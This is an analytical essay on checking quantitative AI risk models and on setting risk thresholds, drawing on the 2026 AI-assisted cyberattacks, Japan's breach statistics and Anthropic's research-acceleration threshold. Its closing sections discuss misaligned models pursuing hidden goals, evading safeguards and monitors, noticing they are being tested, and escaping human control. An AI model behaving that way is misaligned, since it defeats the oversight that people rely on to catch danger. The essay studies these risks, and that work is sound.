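In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test. Suppose an observer initially considers these two figures equally likely. The chance of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7% if the risk is 0.3% and 98.5% if it is 1.5%, so each year without one multiplies the odds in favor of the lower figure by 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012.

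| Years without an event | Probability that the risk is 0.3%, not 1.5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 50 | 65% |
| 100 | 77% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 243 | 95% |

The rule of three gives a similar answer, since 3/0.015 is 200 years. Even if the true risk were 0.3% a year, the chance of 200 years without an event would be only 55%. A single epidemic in the first year would be stronger evidence than a century without one, because it would put the odds at five to one in favor of the 1.5% figure.

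The Brier score does not help here. In a year without a catastrophe, the two forecasts score 0.000009 and 0.000225, and a forecaster who says 0% every year scores better than both until one occurs. The risk would also change over two centuries as AI, medicine and the number of capable people changed.

Jackson and colleagues contrast this with flood insurance, where analysts can check their models against flood records. Getting the same kind of evidence about AI catastrophes would mean waiting for the events that the risk models are supposed to help prevent. The participants in their workshop didn't resolve this problem, but they identified several partial checks.

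### What partial checks can confirm

#### Testing one step

An uplift trial can test a single number in a risk model. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the trial's result with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model, because the updated model will automatically agree with the trial. In Active Site's laboratory trial, this kind of comparison showed that forecasters had expected about five times as many novices to succeed with AI as actually did. Forecasts of when AI will reach a certain ability are also quick to check, and the worm study's dates for AI-developed exploits already look too late.

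A trial can show that one estimate is badly wrong, but it doesn't test the estimates for the other steps or for how many people will try. If a model multiplies ten estimates, each typically off by a factor of three and with independent errors, measuring one of those quantities perfectly would reduce the typical error of the product only from a factor of about 32 to about 27.

#### Smaller harms

Analysts can also check how well a model predicts incidents that are common enough to count, then extend the result to larger incidents. The heavy-tailed cyberattacks in the severity discussion had an exponent of 1.25. The next table changes only this exponent. A lower exponent makes very large losses more common.

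| Exponent | Share of incidents above $20 million | Share above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1.25 | 42% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 0.1% |

The three curves are hard to tell apart at $20 million but differ tenfold at $1 billion. An analyst would need about 100 incidents to estimate the exponent to within 0.25. This assumes large and small incidents lie on one curve, but a self-spreading worm may cause a different pattern of damage from ordinary ransomware.

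#### Near misses

A near miss can show that a route to disaster exists and where it failed. WannaCry's accidental kill switch, for example, stopped a worm that had already passed every other obstacle. To estimate the rate of disasters from near misses, an analyst also has to estimate the chance that each kind would end in disaster. Twenty near misses a year imply one disaster a year if that chance is 5%, but one every five years if it is 1%.

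Jackson and colleagues find that near misses involving AI are poorly documented. Workshop participants suggested copying NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports that companies had hesitated to give directly to regulators. Such a system would reveal more ways a disaster could happen, but the number of near misses it recorded would still depend on how willing people were to report them.

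#### Backtesting

In a backtest, the analyst gives the model the conditions of a past year and compares its output with what happened. SaferAI did a simple version when it compared its ransomware baseline with recorded ransom payments. A backtest can expose a baseline that is wrong by a factor of ten. A good match is weaker evidence, because errors can cancel. For example, a model with twice the real number of attackers and half their real success rate would still give the right number of successful attacks.

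The records are also uncertain. Workshop participants noted that sources disagree widely about the damage from the same kinds of attack. Public databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI was involved, even when other sources confirm that it was. As attackers come to use AI routinely, data on attacks without it will become scarce, and researchers may have to recruit people for uplift trials to find out what attackers could do unaided.

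#### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis does not require data on outcomes. The analyst varies one input across its plausible range and sees how much the risk estimate changes. If the estimate hardly changes, an error in that input matters little. In Righetti's model of a lone attacker, the baseline risk depends heavily on the intent of biology PhDs, so better evidence about intent would be valuable.

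Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether Shapley values are stable. These values, which come from game theory, divide a change in the output among the inputs that caused it. For the invented computer crime in the first section, a higher success rate and 100 extra groups together added $25 million of harm. Whichever change comes first adds $10 million and the other adds $15 million. Averaging over the two orders gives each change a Shapley value of $12.5 million. If the most important input stays the same when the analyst uses different experts' estimates, the model is at least consistent. It can still be wrong, because varying its inputs won't reveal a route to harm that it leaves out.

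### AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2026

Cybersecurity has more incidents to count than any other area of catastrophic AI risk, and in late 2026 analysts had their best chance so far to compare risk models with actual events.

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes attacks by AI agents since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, organizations in several sectors had reported attacks with software that lets AI agents carry out much of an intrusion. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It gave no number for the "marked rise", so nobody can score a numerical forecast against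 it.

Three weeks earlier, British officials had warned that incidents would rise. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. That report and the later statement can both be true, because the attacks described in the later statement used old weaknesses. The evidence may also have taken weeks to reach the agency. If so, a model checked in early November would have seemed to predict too many attacks.

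The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on December 5, describes AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI. The FBI warning lists signs of an AI agent at work, such as very fast decisions and quick changes to requests that fail, but doesn't give the number of attacks. Skinner adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools. Without a count, both reports are hard to compare with a forecast.

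#### Japan's breach reports

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission has published a table of recent trends in data leaks, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), which gives monthly counts of reports of unauthorized access from April to mid-October.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of leaks affecting over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
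| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in October was about 7.5 times the average for the previous six months. The 2,094 reports in the table also far exceed the previous fiscal year's total of 1,256, which Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) takes from Kyodo News.

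The number of reports can differ from the number of attacks, though. The commission notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same event, that the numbers are preliminary, and that they exclude finance and telecommunications. The table also groups reports by when they arrived, so some of October's may concern earlier attacks.

One attack on a shared supplier can greatly increase the count. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on an information service that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, the attack would produce more reports than the commission received in the six and a half months its table covers.

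Companies may also have become more willing to look for breaches and report them. In the middle of the October surge, the Personal Information Protection Commission's *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」の公表（令和８年10月７日）* (2026) announced a public alert about large leaks. But the share of very large leaks rose from 1.5% of reports between April and September to 2.7% in October, when it should have fallen if the surge had consisted mainly of minor incidents that companies used to ignore. The rise suggests a real increase in harm, though a few large suppliers could account for several of the 22 reports.

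#### How much of the rise AI caused

The commission's table doesn't record whether attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the Japanese attacks as powered by AI tools. The National Cybersecurity Office, however, treated AI use as a possibility, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). Poor basic security alone probably doesn't explain the surge, because it existed before October too.

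An attack confirmed to have used AI might still have happened without it. When criminals who would have attacked anyway switch from older tools to an AI agent, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises but the total number of attacks doesn't. AI's marginal risk includes only the additional attacks and damage that result from its use.

As a rough illustration with invented corrections, suppose shared suppliers and duplicate reports doubled the number of reports per attack in October, and greater awareness made companies 1.5 times as likely to report. The 7.5-fold rise in reports would then reflect a 2.5-fold rise in attacks. If AI caused two thirds of the additional attacks, it would account for a doubling compared with the earlier months, which would still be serious but far smaller than the 7.5-fold rise in reports.

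Timing alone is poor evidence that one event caused another. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, US air traffic and several large banks just as the FBI was warning about an AI hacking tool called ARTEX. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials had linked none of the outages to the tool.

Defenders also affect the count. Software companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in a month. Those fixes may have prevented attacks, so the record could understate what attackers' new tools would have done against unchanged defenses. The NCSC says the AI agents are noisy and easy to spot, so defenders may notice more failed attempts than they did when people attacked by hand, which could inflate the count.

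#### What the record implies for the models

The events of late 2026 support the direction of SaferAI's forecasts. In seven of their nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues had predicted that the AI of October 2025 would increase losses, partly by enabling more attackers and more attempts. The NCSC's account also suggests that quantity mattered, since cheap agents were finding familiar weaknesses faster. The benchmark indicators in SaferAI's models measure the hardest task an AI system can solve, so they could miss the danger from easy tasks done cheaply and many times.

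The record can't confirm the size of the predicted increases. SaferAI's models estimate yearly losses in dollars for particular attackers and victims, whereas Japan counts reports from all kinds of organizations. The British and American warnings fit almost any prediction of more attacks, whether 20% more or five times as many. The AI systems in use had also improved since October 2025, so even a perfect count of attacks in late 2026 would not be a reliable test of estimates for the older systems.

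A better test would be to forecast numbers that someone will publish anyway. Before each quarter, SaferAI or another group could give a 90% range for the number of breach reports in Japan, the number of leaks affecting over a million people, and the share of investigated attacks in which AI agents took part. After several years, about nine in ten results should fall within the ranges. The forecasters would need to fix the definitions in advance, including how to count an attack on a supplier with thousands of customers.

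### Why fitted curves go out of date

A curve that fits this year's attacks may not fit next year's, because attackers and defenders react to what they see. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models represent a single moment, with one likely attack path and a fixed level of defense.

Votes-to-seats curves have the same problem, though they change more slowly. The slope of Britain's curve nearly halved between 1955 and 2010 as the two main parties' voters became more concentrated in different places, although the election rules stayed the same.

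Something similar could happen if defenses become more uneven. Suppose the strength of targets' defenses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and an AI agent can break into any target whose defenses are weaker than its ability. If its ability is one unit above the average defense, it can break into 84% of targets. The table shows how two changes in defenses would affect that figure.

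| Defenses | Share of targets the agent can break into | Share after the agent gains one more unit of ability |
|---|---|---|
| As originally measured | 84% | 98% |
| Every target one unit stronger | 50% | 84% |
| Same average, twice the spread | 69% | 84% |

If every target improves, an analyst who keeps the original curve will overestimate the current danger and underestimate the effect of the next model, which will add 34 points instead of the 14 that the curve predicts. If large companies improve while small ones fall behind, the spread widens and the curve flattens, as Britain's did.

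Attackers also adapt. ARTEX's developer took down the original code in October after its misuse became public, but copies and a commercial version kept circulating, according to JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the FBI's November alert. By early November, researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. A risk model that assumed the withdrawal ended use of the tool would have underestimated the number of attackers, although some of the panels may belong to legitimate security testers.

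Jackson and colleagues describe two ways to deal with such changes. Analysts can model how attackers and defenders react, which adds many more uncertain numbers, or they can keep a simpler model and update it often. Workshop participants didn't agree on how often, but they generally favored updating after important new evidence over following a fixed calendar alone. They also worried that the field had too few resources to keep up.

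For cyberattacks, the following schedule would combine regular checks with faster updates when something important changes.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every month | Compare new incident counts with the forecasts, without changing the model |
| Every three months | Refit the number of attempts, success rates and defenses |
| Within two weeks of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption | Re-estimate the steps it affects |
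| Every year | Look for missing attack routes, ask experts again about intent and damage, and publish the full forecasting record |

The three-month interval was chosen because AI is improving quickly. METR estimates that the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will grow about 1.8-fold between quarterly updates and tenfold between yearly ones. Refitting every month would risk responding to random variation, especially for large incidents, which are rare.

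Japan's figures show why updating risk estimates on a fixed schedule isn't enough. At September's rate, the commission would have expected about 162 reports in the first 16 days of October. Even if reports usually arrived in groups of ten from the same attack, the standard deviation would have been only about 40, so the 830 reports it received were far outside the normal range. A count like that should prompt an immediate check of how companies are reporting, then an update to the risk estimate if the rise in attacks is real.

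Refitting the model on this schedule can hide mistakes, so the analysts should save each version and score it only on events that came after they fitted it. They should also run the previous version alongside the new one for a few months. If the old version predicts those months better, the analysts probably mistook a temporary surge for a lasting change when they refitted the model.

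## Setting limits on capability or on risk

A risk estimate affects a decision only when someone compares it with a limit. A regulator could refuse to license an AI system whose yearly chance of causing a disaster is above a certain figure. That figure would be a risk threshold, a limit stated as a probability or expected amount of harm. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability that trigger extra safeguards.

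Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared capability thresholds with risk thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). In one of their examples of a risk threshold, an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals doing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommended using both. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those when deciding what to do with a model.

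### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Righetti's model of a lone attacker has enough numbers to try converting a risk limit into a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most 0.15 percentage points to the yearly probability of a deliberate epidemic, which would double his baseline. By his best guesses, each extra percentage point of science graduates who can do the laboratory work adds about 0.03 points to that probability. The threshold would then be reached when AI raises the share of science graduates who succeed in a laboratory trial by about five percentage points. But that figure depends on how many graduates would attempt an attack, and Righetti's range for this is from a tenth of his best guess to ten times it.

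| Science graduates who would try, per million per year | Uplift that uses up the risk limit |
|---|---|
| 0.003 | About 50 points |
| 0.03 | About 5 points |
| 0.3 | About 0.5 points |

The same risk limit can therefore justify capability thresholds a hundredfold apart, such as half a point of uplift and 50 points. A trial the size of Active Site's could not measure an uplift as small as the lower threshold, while a model that reached the higher one would alarm almost anyone.

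Companies prefer capability thresholds partly because of this uncertainty. A developer can test a model before release without knowing what terrorists intend, and an outside evaluator can repeat the test. But a company that sets its threshold at five points without doing the calculation has still made an assumption about intent that nobody else can see.

A risk threshold also accounts for changes outside the AI model, such as stronger defenses or more attackers. However, every uncertain number in the risk model affects the decision, and the total risk estimate still omits any scenario that nobody has modeled.

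Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. For AI, they suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with preset limits before certifying a system.

### What the current rules require

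The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring a risk estimate. Measure 3.3 calls for risk modeling, and Measure 3.4 calls for an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros or a single word such as "moderate". To decide whether a risk is acceptable, companies normally set measurable tiers under Measure 4.1. They must define these tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates.

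California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law sets a threshold for severity but not for probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Large developers must publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and they choose the thresholds themselves.

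The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law, including its threshold of 50 people. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

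None of these rules limits how likely a disaster may be, so the companies decide that themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The study comes from SaferAI, which builds quantitative risk models and developed the standard behind the criteria, so a company that favors capability thresholds might dispute the scores. Still, terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" are hard to check whatever criteria are used.

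Vague wording may also protect a company legally, because a framework that promises little is hard to violate. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

They also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Suppose each company may release a model if it adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk from what people can already get elsewhere. Ten releases in a row, from any mix of companies, could each meet this limit and together add a full percentage point. A fixed baseline avoids the problem. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, compared a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. But it allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

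### What a cut-off does to a noisy score

Many parliaments also have a cut-off. In Germany, a party needs 5% of the national vote to receive a proportional share of the seats, unless it wins at least three constituencies. In the 2025 election, the BSW party got 4.98%, about 9,500 votes short, and won no seats. With 5%, it would have had about 35 of the 630 seats, and the parties that formed the government would not have had a majority.

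Officials count nearly every vote, so the 5% rule applies to a party's actual share. A capability evaluation is more like an opinion poll. If a party gets 4.9% in a random poll of 1,000 voters, the standard error is about 0.7 points, and there is a 44% chance that its true support is above 5%. If it gets 5.1%, the chance is 56%. The two results are almost the same evidence, but a rule that treated them as exact would give the party no seats at 4.9% and dozens at 5.1%.

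Now suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least half of a certain kind of task. An evaluator tries 200 of these tasks and the model solves 94, or 47%. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is

√(0.47 × 0.53/200) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The measured score is 3 points below the line, which is 0.85 standard errors. If the evaluator had no strong expectation beforehand, the chance that the model's true rate is above 50% is about 20%.

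| Measured score | Chance that the true rate is above 50% |
|---|---|
| 43% | 2% |
| 45% | 8% |
| 47% | 20% |
| 49% | 39% |
| 51% | 61% |

A strict cut-off also gives companies a reason to test repeatedly. A model with a true success rate of 51% has about a 39% chance of scoring below 50% on one set of 200 tasks. If the company can run three separate sets and report the lowest score, the chance that the reported score is below 50% rises to about 77%. The framework should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and specify how the company will combine the results.

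Some of these errors matter less than the example suggests. A party's number of seats jumps at 5%, but a model that solves 51% of the tasks is probably only a little more dangerous than one that solves 49%, unless the score-to-risk curve is very steep at that point. The safeguards do change abruptly at the threshold, so a framework with several tiers, each adding a few safeguards, would make any single mistake less serious.

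### Working out a safety margin

A company can allow for measurement error by acting before the score reaches the line. How much earlier depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the model is over the line, C the cost of leaving out safeguards it needs, and c the cost of adding safeguards it doesn't need. Adding them is the cheaper choice if

p × C > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c/(c + C)

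If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act whenever p is above 1/20, or 5%. On a bell curve, p reaches 5% when the measured score is 1.645 standard errors below the line. With a standard error of 3.5 points, the safety margin is about 5.8 points.

| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a false alarm | Act if the chance is above | Act from a score of |
|---|---|---|
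| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% | 47.1% |
| 19 times | 5% | 44.2% |
| 99 times | 1% | 41.9% |

People will disagree about how much worse one error is than the other, but the margin isn't very sensitive to that ratio. Raising it from 19 to 99 lowers the action line by just over two points. Test size matters more. Using 800 tasks instead of 200 halves the standard error, and therefore the margin.

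Adding tasks doesn't reduce errors that affect the whole test. The EU code requires safety margins that allow for weak testing methods, improvements in capability after the test and uncertainty about how well safeguards work. If the evaluator thinks better tools would have added 3 points to the score, and that the model could gain another 4 before the next test, the action line in the third row falls from 44.2% to about 37%.

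Improvement between tests can be the largest part of the margin. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, a company that tests every three months and wants to act before its models reach a 40-hour horizon would have to set its alert threshold at about 22 hours, even if it could measure horizons perfectly. Google DeepMind's framework similarly sets alert thresholds for its early-warning tests, meant to flag a model that might reach a critical capability before the next round of testing.

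### A measurement just under Anthropic's line

Anthropic had a real case of a score close to a threshold in 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the company's latest framework, in effect since July. Models cross it when overall AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI doing research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

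Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's own analysis of Anthropic's benchmark index gave 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

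If 1.9 is the middle of the range of likely values, and the upper half follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 40%. Acting would then be the better choice if a missed crossing is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

The 40% covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods of analysis gave METR speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not be the baseline that Anthropic's framework requires. Most of the METR team settled on a speedup of about two, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

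The evidence was so close to the threshold that people reached different conclusions. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks the company had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

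Outsiders can't easily settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern about AI risk as well as about profits, but the redactions leave the public unable to recalculate a number that determines whether a safety threshold applies.

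### When low risk depends on limited capability

METR had reviewed a different part of the same risk report in October, on whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that this risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

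The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and METR did not change any conclusions before publication.

An argument that risk is low because capability is limited gets weaker as scores rise. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is the product of three numbers: a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 1% chance that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that safeguards fail to stop it. The risk is then 0.05%. If the chance that a later model is capable enough rises to 50%, the risk becomes 2.5%, fifty times as high, even though alignment and safeguards are no worse. More capable models may also be better at evading safeguards. If the chance that safeguards fail also rises, to 80%, the risk is 4%.

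To keep the risk at 0.05%, the company would need to make dangerous goals or safeguard failures much less likely and have evidence that it had done so. A method that rarely detects danger can't provide that evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the company's method gives a result of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A "low" result would then reduce the reviewer's estimate only to about 16%. If the method gave a "low" result only 10% of the time when the risk is high, that result would reduce the estimate to under 3%.

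The evidence that capabilities are limited has also become weaker. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because Anthropic supplied other evidence that the model was in line with the existing trend.

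Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but gave no number for either rating.

Anthropic's own case depends on more than capability. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other forms of misalignment. If METR is wrong to discount the last two arguments, the risk could stay low as capabilities rise. But Anthropic also acknowledges that models may be more aware of being tested than it believes, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, either of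 which would weaken several of its arguments.

A risk threshold would not currently solve this problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Two analysts could agree on a limit of one in a thousand per year but have no common way to check whether a model's risk was below it.

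Stelling and colleagues favor a rule that when a measure of capability passes its threshold, a measure of safeguards must reach a matching level. If it can't, the company pauses development or deployment. In the invented example, a company whose models had become capable of causing a catastrophe could no longer justify continuing by citing safeguards that were adequate before.

Anthropic's current framework is less binding than that. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticized the company for abandoning commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that a company's safety practices influence the rest of the industry more when that company is at the frontier. If he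 is right, a pause by Anthropic alone might reduce the total risk by less than the risk from its own models. Calvin's objection still applies to the threshold, because a company that can continue after crossing it has not set a maximum on the risk.
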